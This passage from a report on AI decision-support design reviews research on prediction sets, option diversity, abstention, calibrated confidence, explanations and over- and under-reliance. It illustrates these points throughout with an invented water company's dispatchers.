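But this guarantee holds only on average. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that even researchers misread it as applying to each individual case. Suppose 80% of the company's faults are burst mains and 20% come from one old district. Lists that contain the true cause for 97.5% of the burst mains but only 60% of the old district's faults still average 90% coverage. A dispatcher in the old district who reads "90% coverage" will trust the list far too much. Some versions of the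 method guarantee coverage for each group separately, but they need more data.

The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases differ from the old ones, for example after a hard frost. The company has to recompute the cut-off after every monthly retraining, because each cut-off is valid only for the version of the model it was computed for.

Hullman and colleagues also criticize conformal sets for not showing which members are more likely. A person who sees "valve or joint" can't tell a 60–25 split from an even one. The researchers cite work showing that such sets are ideal for someone who wants to limit the worst possible result, but not everyone has that aim. The designer can also display the probabilities, if they are reliable.

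High coverage doesn't necessarily produce the best decisions either, since it makes the lists longer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore tune α on people's actual answers. They assume that a person who finds the right answer in a list would also find it in any shorter list that still contained it, and that a person who misses it would also miss it in any longer list. Each answer then gives evidence about many values of α, so they need fewer trials. In tests on 1,080 photographs, this method clearly outperformed standard bandit algorithms. Nobody can verify the assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same case for the first time with two different lists.

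Conformal prediction fits diagnosis better than repair planning. It needs past cases with a known right answer, and the company never learns whether the plans it didn't carry out would have worked.

### How different the options must be

Suppose the dispatcher sees three plans: replace the valve tonight, replace it tomorrow morning, or replace it with a different make. All three fail if the valve isn't faulty. The dispatcher can choose the timing or the make, but has no other repair to choose from. The list may also make the diagnosis look well supported, because all three plans assume it.

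The margin rule tends to produce lists of near-identical plans because their scores are nearly identical too. If one is within the margin, the others usually are as well. If the company shows at most four plans, these near-duplicates can take the place of a different plan that scored slightly lower.

One way to measure variety is to describe each plan by a few features that matter to the decider, such as the part, the method, the timing and the length of the shut-off. The distance between two plans is the share of features on which they differ. Replacing the valve tonight and replacing it tomorrow differ only in timing, so their distance is 0.25. Replacing the valve tonight and clamping the joint tonight differ in everything but timing, so their distance is 0.75. The smallest distance in the set is more useful than the average, because the average can be high even when two plans are duplicates.

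A more telling measure is the chance that at least one plan would work. If there is a 60% chance that the valve is at fault and a 30% chance that the joint is, three valve plans give a 60% chance of including one that works. Replacing one of them with a plan to clamp the joint raises that to 90%. This measure depends on the model's probabilities being roughly right, but it ignores differences between plans that don't matter, such as the make of the valve.

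The company can use either measure to group similar plans and then show only the best of each group, if it is within the margin. Showing a different but poor plan raises the count without raising c, and some dispatchers will pick it.

Asking several AI systems is another way to look for variety, and *More Isn't Always Better* suggests this works only up to a point. In its main experiment, 260 people made predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on 70% of the cases. People did better with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. On incomes, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs gave no reliable improvement over one.

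If five such AIs made independent errors, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But these AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. People also had trouble using the AIs' disagreement. Their accuracy improved when the AIs split four to one, but not when they split three to two.

People tended to follow the AIs when all of them agreed, whether or not the AIs were right. When three AIs unanimously gave a wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one AI dissented, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. But unanimity also made people more likely to accept a correction they needed, so a dissenting AI reduces over-reliance and also causes some under-reliance. In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone made no difference to accuracy.

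These panels gave opinions on yes-or-no questions rather than proposing plans. Still, if the company gets its options from several models, a note that "three models recommend this" would mislead when the three are versions of one model or learned from the same records.

### Whether the decider may go outside the set

The main argument for a binding set, one that the decider has to choose from, is that people are bad at judging when to trust an AI. They have to make that judgement in each case with ordinary advice, but with a binding set they only have to find the best option on the list.

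Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in their photograph experiment. Some participants had to choose from the set, while others could also answer "Other" and pick any remaining category. People were 76.0% accurate on their own, and the classifier was 84.8% accurate. Across all useful settings, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could go outside it.

The objection to binding sets is that the person can't choose the right answer if the set omits it, however obvious it is. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use the term "counterfactual harm" for the worst form of this problem, in which someone who would have succeeded alone fails because of the system. They developed a way to keep such cases below a limit that the designer sets. When they applied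 it to human predictions from two earlier studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the designer has to decide how much average accuracy to give up to reduce it.

Which argument wins depends on how often the set misses and how well people cope when it does. With an open set, where the decider may go outside:

chance of a good decision = c × h′ + (1 − c) × r

Here r is the chance that the decider finds a good option when the set has none. The new h′ is usually lower than h, because people sometimes abandon a set that contained a good option. If r is 40% and the set contains a good option 95% of the time, opening the set lets the decider find a good option that it lacked in 2 cases out of 100, and a drop of just over 2 points from h to h′ cancels that benefit. If the set contains a good option only 80% of the time, this happens in 8 cases out of 100, and it takes a 10-point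 drop to cancel the benefit.

This helps to explain the photograph result and why it may not carry over to dispatching. The participants had only the picture, which the classifier also had, and the right answer was always one of 16 known categories. A dispatcher may know that the crew's digger has broken down, and no list of all possible repairs exists. Both make it more likely that the set lacks a good option and that the dispatcher can think of one. The set should be open for work like this, both for that reason and because a dispatcher who can't refuse a bad set can't fairly be held responsible for the result.

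A "none of these" option leaves the set open in a more limited way. It lets the decider reject all the proposals without immediately having to suggest an alternative.

| Design | If no option is good | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Binding set | The decider has to pick a bad option | Failures that the decider could have prevented |
| "None of these" | The decider rejects the set, and someone has to supply another plan | Delay, if nobody has arranged what happens next |
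| Open set | The decider writes a plan | The decider leaves a good set for a worse idea |

The invented company could use both of the last two. A dispatcher would press "none of these", give a short reason, and then either write a plan or pass the fault to a senior colleague. If accepting a plan takes one click and rejecting the set takes ten minutes of typing, tired dispatchers will accept mediocre plans, and the records will show those plans as choices. A rise in the share of faults that end in "none of these" is also an easily tracked warning that c is falling, although it will miss cases where nobody noticed that a better plan existed.

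How people read the list affects whether they notice that an option is missing. Hullman and colleagues describe two habits from earlier studies. Some people form their own judgement and then check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the options in the set. People with the second habit are unlikely to notice the absence of an option they never thought of. The company could encourage the first habit by asking people, for some faults, to make their own choice before they see the plans.

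### When to offer nothing

The margin rule always keeps the top-scoring action, so it never returns an empty list, even when every action is poor. A conformal set can be empty if no answer is likely enough, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose freely in those cases. With the margin rule, the designer has to add abstention, where the AI advisor deliberately offers nothing. The simplest trigger is a top score below a set minimum. Others are a missing sensor reading, a type of fault the model has rarely seen, and evidence that deciders do better without advice on similar cases.

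Abstention also affects how people treat later advice. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants who rated their own skill highly accepted more of the later advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline. When these participants' first answer was wrong, acceptance started at about the same level in both groups, then fell from 56.7% to 41.4% with constant advice but went from 60.6% to 67.2% after the AI had withheld some. The advice was sound throughout, so bad advice can't explain the fall.

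Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference partly to mental effort. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while other participants reported no change. But they estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The comparison is complicated because when the AI abstained for one group, it recommended a different, equally good option to the other. They found no sign that this disagreement caused the decline, but only 115 of the 455 participants were self-rated experts.

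Participants in that experiment had been told in the instructions that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. Without that explanation, a dispatcher who sees an empty screen may assume that the software has crashed or that the fault is trivial. The invented company should state the reason on the screen, for example "no plan reached the minimum score" or "no pressure reading since Tuesday". The second message also shows the dispatcher what to find out next. For trainees, the screen should include a senior dispatcher's phone number, because the cases in which the AI has no options to propose will often be the hardest.

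## What to show the person who chooses

Once the option set is ready, the designer has to decide what to put beside each option. A dispatcher who sees only the names of three repair plans has nothing but memory and experience to judge them by. Each extra item should let the dispatcher check something, as in these examples from the invented water company:

| Item | What the decider can check | Example |
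|---|---|---|
| Facts the AI used | Whether they are correct and recent | The pressure reading dates from before last night's repair |
| Confidence | Whether the plan needs a second look | 80% likely to work |
| A reason | Whether the conclusion follows from the facts | Pressure falls only below the valve |
| Evidence for and against | Whether anything contradicts the plan | A crew serviced the valve in March |
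| Differences on each objective | What the plan gives up | The cheaper plan takes a day longer |
| What the AI could not see | Whether the decider knows it | No data on whether the digger is free |
| Past record on similar cases | Whether to believe the confidence | 31 of 50 similar repairs worked |

If the decider can't make the check, or doesn't bother to, the item mostly makes the option look better supported than it is.

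### Calibrated confidence

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of 100 plans marked 80% likely to work, about 80 should work. If only 62 do, the AI is overconfident, and a dispatcher who believes the figure will skip checks worth making.

Testing this takes more cases than people tend to expect. A perfectly calibrated advisor would usually get between 72 and 88 of those 100 plans right. With only 20 plans, it could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right, so the company couldn't tell whether the true success rate was 80% or 70%. And if dispatchers use their own knowledge to reject bad plans, the plans that crews carry out will succeed more often than the AI's plans in general, and the AI will look better calibrated or more cautious than it is.

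Calibration alone doesn't make the figure useful. If three quarters of all repair plans work, an advisor that gives every plan a 75% chance of working is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the person choose between them.

People act on confidence figures whether or not the figures are accurate. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. The researchers picked the claims so that the AI was wrong as often at high certainty as at low. People still used its verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The company should therefore check calibration before it displays any confidence figure, and again after each retraining.

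### Recommending, explaining, or neither

AI advisors usually recommend one option and explain why. The explanation is supposed to help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this has mostly failed. Many people barely engage with explanations. Those who engage are given reasons for the recommended option and against the others, so someone who disagrees gets no help in testing their own idea.

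Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, makes no recommendation. The software narrows the options to the plausible ones, the person chooses which to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each chosen option. In Miller's sketch for skin lesions, the software narrows seven diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can also compare any two diagnoses, even if the AI favours neither.

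Miller draws on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller also cites work in which visual tools for comparing options made decisions faster and more accurate, which gives some support for showing trade-offs side by side.

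Recommending an option is quick, and it tells the decider the AI's first choice, which is useful information when the AI is more accurate than the decider. Miller accepts that recommendations may suit decisions made at scale, and proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. The dispatchers in the invented example are a borderline case because they handle about ten faults a day. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

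### Tests of evidence without a recommendation

In an early test, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people evidence for and against each answer led to more accurate decisions than showing either a recommendation or an explanation alone. People relied less on the AI, and under-relied on it slightly more than when they were given recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) got a different result with a more objective task, in which participants classed house prices as low, medium or high from six features.

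Kornowicz's 375 participants each saw 20 facts about four real people, such as their age and education, and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. The measure was the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (estimated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person earns more than the median and 0 if not. An estimate of 80% that the person earns more than the median adds 0.04 to the score if they do and 0.64 if they don't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

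| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Evidence on request is closest to Miller's proposal, and 57 of the 91 people in that group opened both sides every time. But they usually opened them within seconds of each other and don't seem to have weighed them much. When they described afterwards how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the 20 facts, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. They may have relied on the evidence instead of looking at the facts themselves.

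This is only weak evidence against Miller's proposal, because four estimates per person are a noisy measure, the AI was not much better than unaided people, and the participants were not experts. It is better evidence that people can open a list of pros and cons without thinking harder.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. One group had no AI. Three groups got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

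The researchers then separated people's ability to tell real themes from false ones (d′) from how much evidence they needed before saying yes (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that the person accepts, and F is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts a percentage into a distance from 50% on a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(80%) is 0.84.

Suppose one dispatcher identifies 80% of faulty valves and wrongly blames 20% of sound ones, while a colleague identifies 90% and wrongly blames 34%. Their d′ is almost the same, at 1.68 and 1.69, but c is 0 for the first and −0.43 for the second. If half the valves are faulty, they are right 80% and 78% of the time, although the second digs up many more sound valves.

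All three groups that saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without AI, and the drop was largest with an explanation. The threshold for the group that saw only evidence was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. People with more knowledge of the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different.

"Bias" may be too strong a word. Unaided participants had a very cautious threshold, about 1.16 in the fitted model, where 0 is neutral. The recommendations moved people towards neutral, and whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake is worse. The 0.10 gap between a plain recommendation and evidence alone is also small next to standard errors of 0.06. People took 48.5 seconds per decision without a recommendation and 28.9 with one. Still, a company that tracks only overall accuracy could miss a change in the kinds of mistakes its dispatchers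 make, so it should count unnecessary repairs and missed faults separately.

Both of these experiments used laypeople. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following a team whose AI estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The hospital's specialists wanted to compare the model's reading with their own, though the developers had expected them to want an account of its inner workings. The specialists were satisfied with a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of the video, which let them replay the suspicious parts.

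For one infant, the AI put the risk at 76%, while the specialists thought it was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment. The specialists still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely. The study covered nine infants and didn't measure whether decisions improved. It does show that experts will use this kind of evidence, because the evidence leads them back to material they know how to read. For the dispatchers, the equivalent would be a link from each plan to the part of the pressure record it is based on.

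### When a written reason helps and when it misleads

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 laypeople judge whether moles were cancerous. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10. Everyone got the AI's prediction and confidence, and some also got a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation written by a large language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

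| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects hold at other levels of AI accuracy, the explanation raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so its explanations helped on average. They would still do net harm if the harm from each mistake they caused were more than about 3.7 times the benefit of each correct answer they added, as could easily be the case when the mistake is a missed cancer.

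Laypeople benefited even from written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, so they were probably responding to something other than quality. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, credits their expertise with protecting them. That may be right, but they had little accuracy to lose. A better argument for expertise is that medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task.

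Zewe reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone, which raised their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 18 when they also saw a written explanation. That difference could be due to chance. With the explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

Persuasive reasons can sway experts too. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in the first screening round at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures. In it, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 entries on health equity without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and a written rationale. The rationale led screeners, including experts, to follow the recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no significant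 difference on objective ones.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) later analyzed 3,002 decisions from the experiment and found that screeners with AI did better than those without. Screeners complied more with the AI's recommendations when these came with rationales, but the quality of their decisions was no better than with the recommendations alone. The rationales may also have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

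This pattern may be because screeners can check a claim about an objective criterion against the application, but have no such check for a fluent argument about a subjective one. "Expert" here also meant only that the person was affiliated with MIT Solve, which is different from having years of medical practice. For the water company, the difference in what screeners can check suggests giving the dispatcher reasons that point to a fact they can look up. Where plans sacrifice different things, a table of the trade-offs is safer than an argument for one plan.

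Letting the AI tailor its reasons to each dispatcher would also be unwise. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose between AI advisors for everyday dilemmas. They most often (40% of the time) chose an advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. A safety-minded dispatcher might similarly be drawn to any plan that the AI presents as the safe one.

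### Evidence within reach

Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment shows how people use written reasons and the evidence behind them. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Some also got an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other item.

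Neither explanation detectably changed how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one, so the explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. Where the evidence is placed probably matters too, since Warren and colleagues note that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources.

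Even so, people used 36% of the wrong verdicts. Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so it can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without the documents. Some participants also took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, although they couldn't see who had written it.

### Clarifying questions

An AI advisor can also ask the decider for missing information before proposing anything, which makes the proposals fit better but can make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, the AI might choose a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive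 after the deadline.

People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more sound answers unchanged (76% vs. 61%), but also more faulty ones (52% vs. 39%). Calculating from these averages gives a d′ (ability to tell sound answers from faulty ones) of about 0.6 in both groups, and a c (bias, with negative values favoring acceptance) of about −0.4 for those who had answered questions and 0 for the others. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept answers without making them much better at spotting faults. These estimates are only approximate, because some people may have turned down sound answers as a matter of taste.

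The extra trust was also misplaced. People accepted 60% of answers with a fault in a part the AI had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. They felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

The questions are still worth asking, because participants who had answered them requested changes based on preference in 11% of cases instead of 19%. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and running extra checks on what it asked about. If the invented advisor asks whether a crew may close the road tonight, the software should then confirm that the parts are in stock, and the screen should list that check separately from the dispatcher's answer.

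### A display for one fault

Suppose residents of 40 homes report weak pressure. The invented company's AI advisor puts the chance of a faulty valve at 60% and of a leaking joint at 30%, and shows this:

| | Replace the valve | Clamp the joint | Send an inspector, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of restoring pressure | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Similar past repairs that worked | 31 of 50 | 9 of 28 | 18 of 20 |
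| Cost | £2,400 | £600 | £150, plus the repair |
| Normal pressure by | 11 pm tonight | 8 pm tonight | 6 pm tomorrow |
| Main risk | Closing the road for nothing | A second visit | A night of weak pressure |
| Evidence for | Pressure falls below the valve | A caller saw damp ground | Two causes are plausible |
| Evidence against | A crew serviced it in March | The meter shows little lost water | Both crews are free tonight |
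| Unknown | Whether the valve opens fully | The joint's condition | Whether the inspector can reach the joint |

Replacing the valve first wastes £2,400 in 40% of cases, or £960 on average. Clamping the joint first wastes £600 in 70% of cases, or £420 on average. Sending the inspector costs £150. The AI can do this arithmetic, but the dispatcher has to decide whether a 30% chance of sparing 40 homes a night of weak pressure is worth another £270.

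The company has a reason for including each item:

- **Chance and past record** sit next to each other so that the dispatcher can see whether the AI's confidence has been justified, and on how few cases.
- **Cost, time and risk** have separate rows because a single total score would hide how much weight each one carries.
- **Evidence for and against** appears for every plan, with a link to the meter or pressure record, so that the dispatcher can test a favourite as well as confirm it.
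- **Unknowns** tell the dispatcher what to find out. A call to the crew that serviced the valve might settle the first one.

It leaves out other items on purpose:

- **A "recommended" label** could lower the amount of evidence that dispatchers demand. The row of chances already comes close to a recommendation, and Miller warns that probabilities can make people fixate on the likeliest option. But hiding them would remove the most useful figures on the screen. The company could hide them for a random share of faults and compare the results.
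- **A written argument for each plan** would take longer to read than the evidence and might discourage people from opening the records.
- **An account of the model's inner workings** would give the dispatcher nothing to check against the street.
- **A fixed order with the AI's favourite first** would exploit people's tendency to settle on the first suggestion, so the software shuffles the columns.

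## Measuring and reducing over-reliance

However good the display is, the dispatcher still has to decide for each fault whether to follow the AI advisor. Over-reliance and under-reliance both lead to bad repairs, and a company that tracks only one of them may reduce it by causing more of the other.

### Four results of a disagreement

Measuring reliance requires the person's choice before seeing the AI's advice, the advice itself, the person's final answer and the correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that sorts cases by whether the person or the AI was right at first and whether the person then switched. The method leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

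Suppose the invented water company asks dispatchers to name the cause of each fault before and after they see the AI advisor's diagnosis. In 150 cases the dispatcher is wrong at first and the advisor is right. In another 50, the dispatcher is right at first and the advisor is wrong.

| Dispatcher at first | AI advisor | Dispatcher's final answer | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct switch | 90 |
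| Wrong | Right | Stays | Under-reliance | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct refusal | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 20 |

Two rates follow from the table:

correct-switch rate = correct switches / cases where only the AI was right = 90 / 150 = 0.60

correct-refusal rate = correct refusals / cases where only the person was right = 30 / 50 = 0.60

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. These dispatchers gain 90 correct diagnoses by switching and lose 20, so they make 70 more correct diagnoses than they would have alone. But if they had followed the advisor every time, they would have gained 150 and lost 50, for a net gain of 100. With a correct-refusal rate of 0.60, they would need a correct-switch rate above 0.80 to do better than always following the advisor.

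Estimating these rates takes a lot of data. With 30 refusals in 50 cases, the true correct-refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, and the company might have to go through 1,000 faults to find those 50 cases. Testing dispatchers on past faults with known causes would be quicker. Even a blind choice isn't fully independent of the AI, since von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of an AI could also change people's first answers.

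Calculating the rates also requires a known right answer, so they suit diagnosis better than repair planning. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often don't show when clinical AI is useful to clinicians. At the water company, whether the repair held is a better measure of the advisor's usefulness than how often the dispatcher agreed with it.

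### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Most software already records the acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that people accept. Suppose three teams of dispatchers each handle 1,000 faults. The dispatcher and the advisor agree from the start on 800 of them, and the other 200 are the disagreements described above.

| Team | Correct switches (of 150) | Wrong switches (of 50) | Acceptance rate | Correct-switch rate | Correct-refusal rate | Net gain |
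|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 91% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 70 |
| B | 110 | 0 | 91% | 0.73 | 1.00 | 110 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 91% | 0.40 | 0.00 | 10 |

Teams B and C have identical acceptance rates, even though team C accepts every wrong diagnosis and team B accepts none. The share of suggestions that people override has the same weakness. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that an override rate near zero may mean that people accept suggestions uncritically or that the model is accurate, while a high rate may mean that people are tired of alerts.

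Asking people how much they trust the AI doesn't solve the problem either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed research on whether people follow AI advice at the right times. Of 729 search results, only 22 studies met the review's criteria, which included measuring this objectively. Twenty of them used novices, so there is little comparable evidence about people doing their own jobs.

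### How much damage wrong advice does

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

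The physicians who got the faulty recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. The 14 points are an average over all six cases, of which three had faulty recommendations. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with faulty recommendations was about 28 points.

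One objection is that wrong information from any source would have this effect. The trial had no group that got the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, and Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The trial also had no group without AI. The comparison group got sound advice on the same three cases, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

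The objection seems right about the cause, which is a reason not to call the whole effect automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions because they come from an automated system. But the errors are just as harmful whatever their cause. In the trial, physicians who had taken the course and were free to ignore the AI still let many errors through. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all of the physicians had taken it.

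*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how experience affects over-reliance. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
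|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

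An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The dispatchers could be misled in the same way if the list omitted the cause of a failure.

These experiments show that people are susceptible to over-reliance, but it probably matters less often in practice than they suggest. The AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of real breast screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common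 with AI support.

### Under-reliance

Rejecting good advice does as much harm as accepting bad advice if the resulting errors are equally serious. In the invented company's 200 disagreements, under-reliance causes 60 wrong diagnoses and over-reliance causes 20. Real data can show a similar pattern. In Berger and colleagues' comparison, people accepted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time.

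*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw the advice of a simulated AI and then decided again. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 28% of the time. This rate ranged from 13% among radiologists reading knee scans to 44% among orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was more common and more serious than over-reliance.

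The headline finding that professionals relied on the AI appropriately in only 28% of cases needs careful interpretation. The calculation includes cases where the professional and the AI were both right from the start, but counts them as appropriate reliance only if the professional became more confident, so a doctor who was already correct and certain lowers the score.

Access to a strong AI can also do almost nothing to improve people's performance. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

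### Why people accept wrong advice

Checking takes effort, and sometimes the effort isn't worth it to the person who has to make it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the case costs effort λ. The AI is right with probability P(AI), and the person, after making the effort, with probability P(H). Accepting is the better choice for the person if:

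P(AI) × γ − (1 − P(AI)) × β ≥ P(H) × γ − (1 − P(H)) × β − λ

which simplifies to:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a dispatcher who spends ten minutes on a fault finds the right cause 80% of the time, and the AI advisor is right 75% of the time. If being right instead of wrong is worth 100 minutes of work to the dispatcher, then λ / (γ + β) is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.70. The dispatcher should accept the advisor's answer, because investigating takes ten minutes and the 5-point better chance of being right is worth only five.

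Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives. That seems too strong where the person bears all the consequences, since it is sensible to skip a check that takes more time than it saves. The misalignment arises because others bear most of the harm from an error. If a wrong diagnosis loses the company and the residents the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.79 and the dispatcher should check.

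Long runs of good advice make over-reliance worse. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that if AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. If a dispatcher handles ten faults a day, an advisor that is right 95% of the time would give a wrong diagnosis every other day, and one that is right 99% of the time would give one every ten working days. More accurate advisors therefore give people less practice in catching errors.

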